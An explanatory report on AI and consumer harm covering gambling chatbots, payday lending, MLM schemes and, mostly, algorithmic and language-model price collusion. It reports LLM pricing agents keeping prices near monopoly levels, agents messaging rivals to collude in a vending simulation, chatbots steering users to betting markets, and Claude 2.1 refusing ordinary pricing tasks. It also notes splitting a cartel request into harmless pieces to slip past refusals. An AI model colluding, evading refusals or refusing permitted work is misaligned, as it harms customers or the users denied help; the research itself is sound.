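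Every chatbot described the Texas law when the researchers asked directly whether election betting was legal, but fewer than half of the answers to the Austin user mentioned it. Only two runs failed to name a market, so each chatbot named one in at least eight of its 10 runs. That includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, even though OpenAI's usage policy bans real money gambling. Commercial ties may also influence the answers, because Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok.

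### AI that detects problem gambling

The data that helps an operator sell more bets can also show that a customer is in trouble. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes a study in which researchers trained two models to predict which online casino customers reported gambling problems, based on their deposits, bets and playing frequency. The better model had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that 73% of the time it gave a randomly chosen customer who reported problems a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Other models can predict later high-risk gambling from a customer's first seven days.

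An AUC of 0.73 still produces many false alarms. If 50 of an operator's 1,000 customers have a gambling problem, a model with this AUC might catch about 63% of them, or 32 people, while wrongly flagging 30% of the rest, or 285 people. Only about one in ten flagged customers would have a gambling problem. That is accurate enough for sending a message about deposit limits, which does little harm to a wrongly flagged customer, but not for closing accounts.

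*Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a 2026 review, identifies another weakness in studies of harm detection, which check their models against proxies such as betting patterns rather than clinical diagnoses. A model may therefore be better at finding heavy spenders than at finding people harmed by gambling.

Operators also have a mixed incentive to act on a warning, because a customer whom a model flags as at risk will often be one the marketing team most wants to keep. In a simulation in the textbook chapter, which uses invented bettors, the heaviest 5% of bettors supply about half of an operator's revenue. Regulators could require operators to act on the warnings.

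Chatbots may help with treatment too. Gambling Harm Support SA's *Gabi* describes an Australian trial in which 31 people used a therapist-supervised chatbot for 28 days. The chatbot conversed with them safely, and many said they had learned more about their triggers. The trial was too small to show whether they gambled less.

### What a payday loan costs

A typical US payday lender charges $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. The annual percentage rate (APR), which US law requires lenders to disclose, expresses that fee as a yearly rate:

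APR = (15 / 100) × (365 / 14) ≈ 3.91, or about 391%

The yearly rate can make a payday loan look worse or better than it is. Someone who borrows $300 and repays on time pays a $45 fee, which may be less than the penalty for several bounced payments. But a borrower who cannot repay may pay another $45 for a two-week extension, called a rollover. After five rollovers the borrower has paid six fees, or $270, and still owes the original $300.

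The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2014 that more than 80% of payday loans were renewed or followed by another loan within two weeks.

Some of the best studies find that access to payday loans does harm. Melzer (2011), in *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, studied states that banned the loans and compared households near a state that allowed them with households farther away. Households with easier access had more trouble paying their mortgage, rent and utility bills. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, compared applicants just above and just below a lender's credit-score cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Approval roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate.

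Other studies find that payday loans have benefits, especially in an emergency, so a loan at 391% can still be better than a borrower's next option. *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (Morse, 2011) found that after natural disasters in California, foreclosures rose less in areas with payday lenders. *Restricting Consumer Credit Access* (Zinman, 2010) found that when Oregon capped interest rates, some borrowers turned to overdrafts and late bill payments, and their finances seemed to get worse.

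In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a study of a large lender's customers, borrowers on average put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%, and the true figure was 74%. Much of the case for a ban assumes that borrowers don't expect to borrow again, but only the least experienced quarter of borrowers clearly underestimated their future borrowing. Experts surveyed for the study had expected borrowers to be far too optimistic.

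The same borrowers foresaw their debt but would give up money for an incentive to stay out of it, which suggests that they knew they had trouble with self-control. In the study's model, a complete ban on payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, while a limit on repeat loans may help them.

The UK has taken roughly that approach. Since 2015 it has limited charges to 0.8% of the loan per day and total charges to the amount borrowed, and it allows only two rollovers. Borrowing £300 for twelve weeks can cost at most about £202, compared with $270 on a $300 loan in the American example. US rules vary by state. Some states cap annual rates at about 36%, which keeps most payday lenders out, and a federal law sets a similar cap on loans to military families.

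### What AI adds to payday lending

AI could affect payday lending through advertising and decisions about whom to lend to. Given Allcott's results, advertising is the greater worry, because it brings in new customers, and first-time borrowers are the most likely to misjudge how long they will stay in debt. A model that writes a different message for each reader might recruit more of them. This fear is reasonable but lacks evidence, because the main studies of harm cover lending through shops or use data from before generative AI, and they do not measure targeting by algorithm.

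Evidence on lending decisions is only slightly better. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost UK lender whose staff were biased against immigrants and older applicants. The researchers calculated that a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit would have removed the bias and earned the lender more.

Fairer access to an expensive loan does not always benefit the borrower. If a lender earns most from customers who roll a loan over many times and never default, a model trained to maximize profit will learn to approve those customers, while a model trained to predict on-time repayment would approve a different group. Whether AI makes lending safer depends on what the lender trains it to do. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, even when a model made the decision, but it has no matching rule for people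 approved for a loan they cannot afford.

### How regulators tell MLM from a pyramid scheme

A pyramid scheme must fail most of its members because it runs out of recruits. If each participant recruits six others, the eleventh level needs about 363 million people, more than the population of the United States. At every earlier stage, about five in six participants are on the bottom level, with no recruits.

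The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, set out the usual legal test for a pyramid scheme in a 1975 case against Koscot, a cosmetics company. Under this test, participants in a pyramid scheme pay for the right to sell a product and the right to earn recruitment rewards that are unrelated to sales to the product's final users. In 1979 the FTC decided that Amway was not a pyramid scheme, partly because it bought back unsold stock and required its distributors to make retail sales.

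The hard cases involve products that participants buy themselves. A distributor may buy $200 of vitamins a month to use them or to qualify for commissions. Regulators therefore look at how a company pays people in practice and whether it can show that it has real customers. In 2016 Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million and to base most rewards on verified retail sales. In its complaint, the FTC accused the company of deceiving participants about their earnings but did not call it a pyramid scheme.

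A lawful MLM company can leave most of its participants with very little. In *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (2024), FTC staff reviewed 70 companies' published statements about participants' earnings. Most participants received $1,000 or less a year, and in at least 17 of the companies most received nothing. These amounts are generally before expenses, which means many participants will have lost money. Many statements also left out people who earned little or nothing, or emphasized a few high earners.

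The industry usually replies that many people join only to buy products at a discount and never try to earn. That probably explains some of the zeros. It does not excuse a recruiter who promises a full-time income, and the FTC can act against a misleading earnings claim even if the company's structure is legal.

### What AI adds to MLM

In most documented cases, AI is part of the sales pitch. In 2023 California's financial regulator acted against Maxpread Technologies, which claimed to earn high returns by trading with AI and rewarded investors for recruiting others. The chief executive it introduced in a video was an AI-generated avatar reading a script. In 2024 the FTC sued Ascend Ecom, which promised that AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The agency put customers' losses at $25 million or more. Ascend's earnings claims resemble those of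 MLM recruiters, although it sold a business opportunity and was not an MLM company.

These companies could have made much the same promises about foreign exchange or cryptocurrency, so the cases show that promises about AI are persuasive more than they show that AI is an effective recruiting tool. Recruiters have traditionally been limited by how many people they know and how much time they can spend on them. A chatbot that keeps up hundreds of personal conversations could ease those limits. There is good evidence that most MLM participants earn little, but there is not yet good evidence that AI has increased how many people join or how much they lose.

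## Anticompetitive practices: how AI can raise prices or entrench a firm

Rivals who stop competing on price can charge customers more without giving them anything extra. AI can help with this in three ways. A manager can ask a chatbot to help plan a cartel or drive out a competitor. Competing firms can use the same pricing software, which pools their private data. Or each firm can run its own pricing agent, and the agents can keep prices high without being told to.

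Economists call the last outcome tacit collusion, meaning that rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. It has attracted the most research and is the hardest to address through the law. There is little evidence on how often managers ask chatbots for help with a cartel or whether that help makes cartels more common.

### How a high price can hold without an agreement

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. The market model in this example comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used it to test chatbots. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

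q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy neither product.

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, and each seller earns about $22.30 a period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge $1.92 and earn about $33.75 on each.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.92. One could cut its price to $1.66, take many of its rival's customers and earn about $41.00 that period, a gain of $7.25. If they competed only once, both would have a reason to cut, and the price would fall to $1.47.

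Sellers who meet every day must also consider what happens next. Suppose the rival would answer any cut by charging $1.47 from then on. The seller who cut would gain $7.25 once and then lose about $11.45 in every later period. If δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today, keeping the high price pays when

33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41.00 + 22.30δ / (1 − δ)

which works out as

δ ≥ (41.00 − 33.75) / (41.00 − 22.30) ≈ 0.39

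A firm that sets prices daily values a dollar earned tomorrow almost as much as one earned today, so it does better by leaving its price at $1.92. The threat of a price war works even if the sellers never communicate. If it works perfectly, the price war never happens, and an outsider sees only two firms charging the same high price.

### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues showed that simple software can learn this behavior by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given what both sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one of them:

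new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. It picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. The programs knew nothing about the market beforehand and could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

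This was between 70% and 90% across the settings they tried.

High profits alone could mean that the programs had failed to find a better price. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted, with δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, much as expected from the two-seller example.

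Adding sellers reduced the profit gain from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

The main objection to this experiment is how long the training takes. In a typical setting the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 590 days. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to predict how real rivals react.

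### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

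The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version warned the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. A regulator would find nothing in either version that looked like an order to collude. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The profitability wording led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's, while the undercutting wording led to an average price of about $1.69.

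The average price barely changed when the researchers tried an obvious remedy, telling the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. That instruction should make a future price war less of a deterrent.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with the profitability wording. The average price was $1.79, and the profit gain works out at about 43%. GPT-4 had come close to 100% with the same wording, so GPT-5.2 captured less of the possible profit, but its prices were still well above competitive levels. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

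### Is it really collusion?

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) objects that high prices do not prove collusion. Collusion depends on how an agent would respond if its rival undercut it, and prices alone do not show that.

Fish and colleagues have some evidence that agents' written concerns about price wars affect the prices they charge. When the researchers reset their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by about 4 cents. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

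But the retaliation they measured was mild. With the profitability wording, when a rival's price fell by 10 cents, the agent lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period. In the two-seller example, a seller facing such a weak response could cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and keep most of the extra profit. The 1-cent figure is an average over ordinary price movements, so it may understate the reaction to a large cut. Still, part of the effect may come from agents that settle for an acceptable price and stop looking for a better one.

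Customers pay the same whether or not anyone enforces the price, but an unenforced price should be easier to break. When the researchers matched an agent with the profitability wording against one with the undercutting wording, the undercutting agent earned more. That gives each firm a reason to switch to the undercutting wording, although prices stayed above the competitive level even when both agents had it.

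Other work also suggests that the effect depends heavily on the set-up. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient language-model agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When language-model agents faced Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 periods of the test. That is a short test for Q-learning, so the result may partly reflect slow learning.

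But firms will tune their agents. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that repeatedly rewrites agents' instructions to raise profit. Untuned agents colluded only loosely, with unstable prices, while tuned agents kept prices steady and shared the profit more evenly. The tuned instructions also worked in new markets. A firm that tunes its prompts for profit could unintentionally make them collusive.

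Agents can also collude without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and, without communicating, divided the markets among themselves by specializing.

All these markets are much simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality, but they acknowledge that their set-up leaves out many complexities. They also point out that real agents may find it easier to collude because they can talk. In an experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated vending-machine businesses, agents could communicate with each other and did so to collude, which is closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion.

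### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team tracked four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and reactions to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified.

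Stations that buy software may differ from those that do not, for example because they expect better business. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology regardless of conditions at any one station.

Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted. If a station normally makes 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds about 3 cents to the price.

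Better demand forecasts would not easily explain this pattern, since they should also benefit a station with no rivals. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This response to price cuts resembles the punishment in the Q-learning experiment.

The study has two main weaknesses. The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software, so they may have counted some that had not. They also could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same product. If so, the higher margins might come from a shared supplier rather than from separate programs that learned to avoid price cuts.

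### RealPage and shared pricing software

In the American rental market, the shared supplier is RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords and drew on private data from competing buildings. A landlord who knows only public asking rents has to guess whether a high rent will leave apartments empty. Software that uses the rents neighboring landlords actually charge reduces that risk, and if the landlords all follow its recommendations, none of them has to worry much about being undercut.

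ProPublica published an investigation in 2022, and tenants then sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. The Justice Department filed a separate case in 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. Prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure does not isolate the software's effect, because rents also rise for other reasons. RealPage says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

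Estimates of the cost to tenants vary widely. The White House Council of Economic Advisers calculated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost renters in affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the markup at about $25 a month. They also found that landlords with the software responded faster to both rising and falling markets and lowered rents more in downturns, which gives RealPage's defense some support despite the markup.

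RealPage agreed to settle the federal case in November 2025. According to U.S. Department of Justice (2025) filings, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing* adds that the models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. The company also accepted a court-appointed monitor. It paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, Multifamily Dive reported. A July filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) refers to the judgment as already entered, which suggests the court has approved it.

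The tenants' case ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. If the White House estimate is right, the fund for those seven years is less than a tenth of what tenants lost in 2023 alone.

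Some state claims have continued separately. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that one landlord agreed to pay $7 million in penalties. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a judge has let the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. seek fines and injunctions, but not compensation for residents whom the tenants' settlements already cover. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to pursue.

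### The gap in competition law

Competition law generally punishes agreements between firms. To prove price fixing in the United States, prosecutors must show a contract, combination or conspiracy, and EU law requires an agreement or some other form of coordination. A firm that watches its rivals and decides by itself not to cut prices breaks neither rule. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would be lawful in most jurisdictions, even if the result is a collusive price.

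Existing law applies more easily to shared software, because competitors who knowingly feed private data into a common system may have agreed to do so. Using the same product does not by itself break the law. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

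Two states tightened their rules in October 2025. New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords, even if it uses only public data. RealPage challenged the law in court on free-speech grounds. California's law covers every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes it harder for defendants to get such cases dismissed early.

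Neither law does much about separate agents that learn to keep prices high. Two shops that set prices with ChatGPT might be using a shared algorithm under California's definition, but they would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion.

Some economists would target the pricing rule instead of the agreement. A regulator could put an algorithm in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the algorithm punishes the cut, as Calvano and colleagues did. This is more promising for software than for people, because a regulator cannot rerun a manager's decision. But firms also respond quickly to price cuts in normal competition, and a ban on matching lower prices would hurt customers. The regulator would therefore have to check whether prices then return to a high level and stay there.

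Language models make such tests harder because an agent that passes with one prompt may fail when the wording changes slightly. Firms may still be held responsible for what they deploy. Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust prosecutor, told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

### Control of chips, data and distribution

The other risk in the taxonomy, exploiting advantages for monopolistic practices, applies most directly to large AI companies. In an April 2024 update on the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

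The regulator's first concern was that firms with scarce inputs, such as advanced chips, data and expertise, could restrict rivals' access to them. It also warned that firms controlling phones, search engines or office software could steer customers toward their own models, and that partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power. For example, a company that sells cloud computing to a model developer and also offers a competing model could raise the developer's costs, or make its own model the default on devices the developer needs to reach.

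In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff reported finding some of these mechanisms in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and gave the partners access to sensitive technical and business information. The findings concern what the firms could do, and FTC staff did not conclude that they had broken the law. The partnerships also paid for computing power that the young developers could not otherwise have afforded, which helped create competitors to Google's own models.

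In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized search barred the company from exclusive distribution deals. The judge extended the ban to Google's Gemini chatbot to prevent the company from repeating the strategy with AI.

### What a refusal can stop

Refusals work best when someone openly asks for help with a cartel, because the request is easy to recognize. Someone who knows this could instead ask for pieces that look harmless, such as a table of rivals' prices and a polite email about "market stability", and experienced managers may not need the help.

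A chatbot's ability to refuse requests does little to prevent harm from shared pricing software, because a landlord who accepts the software's recommended rent never sends a request that a chatbot could decline. The harm comes from pooled data and from how many competitors follow the recommendations. A chatbot's refusal rate also can't show whether its developer uses chips or distribution to hold back rivals.

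Pricing agents show the limit most clearly. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents kept prices near the monopoly level, although each request was an ordinary one to set a profitable price and no single answer was collusive. When the researchers later asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

A model could refuse to set prices at all. Anthropic's older Claude 2.1 did so in two of three trial runs, citing possible price manipulation, although the simulated seller had no competitor to collude with. Such broad refusals would deny pricing help to every honest shop. A narrower rule could stop an agent from messaging a competitor to propose a price. That would help in a setting like Andon Labs' simulation, but it would not affect agents that communicate only through their prices.
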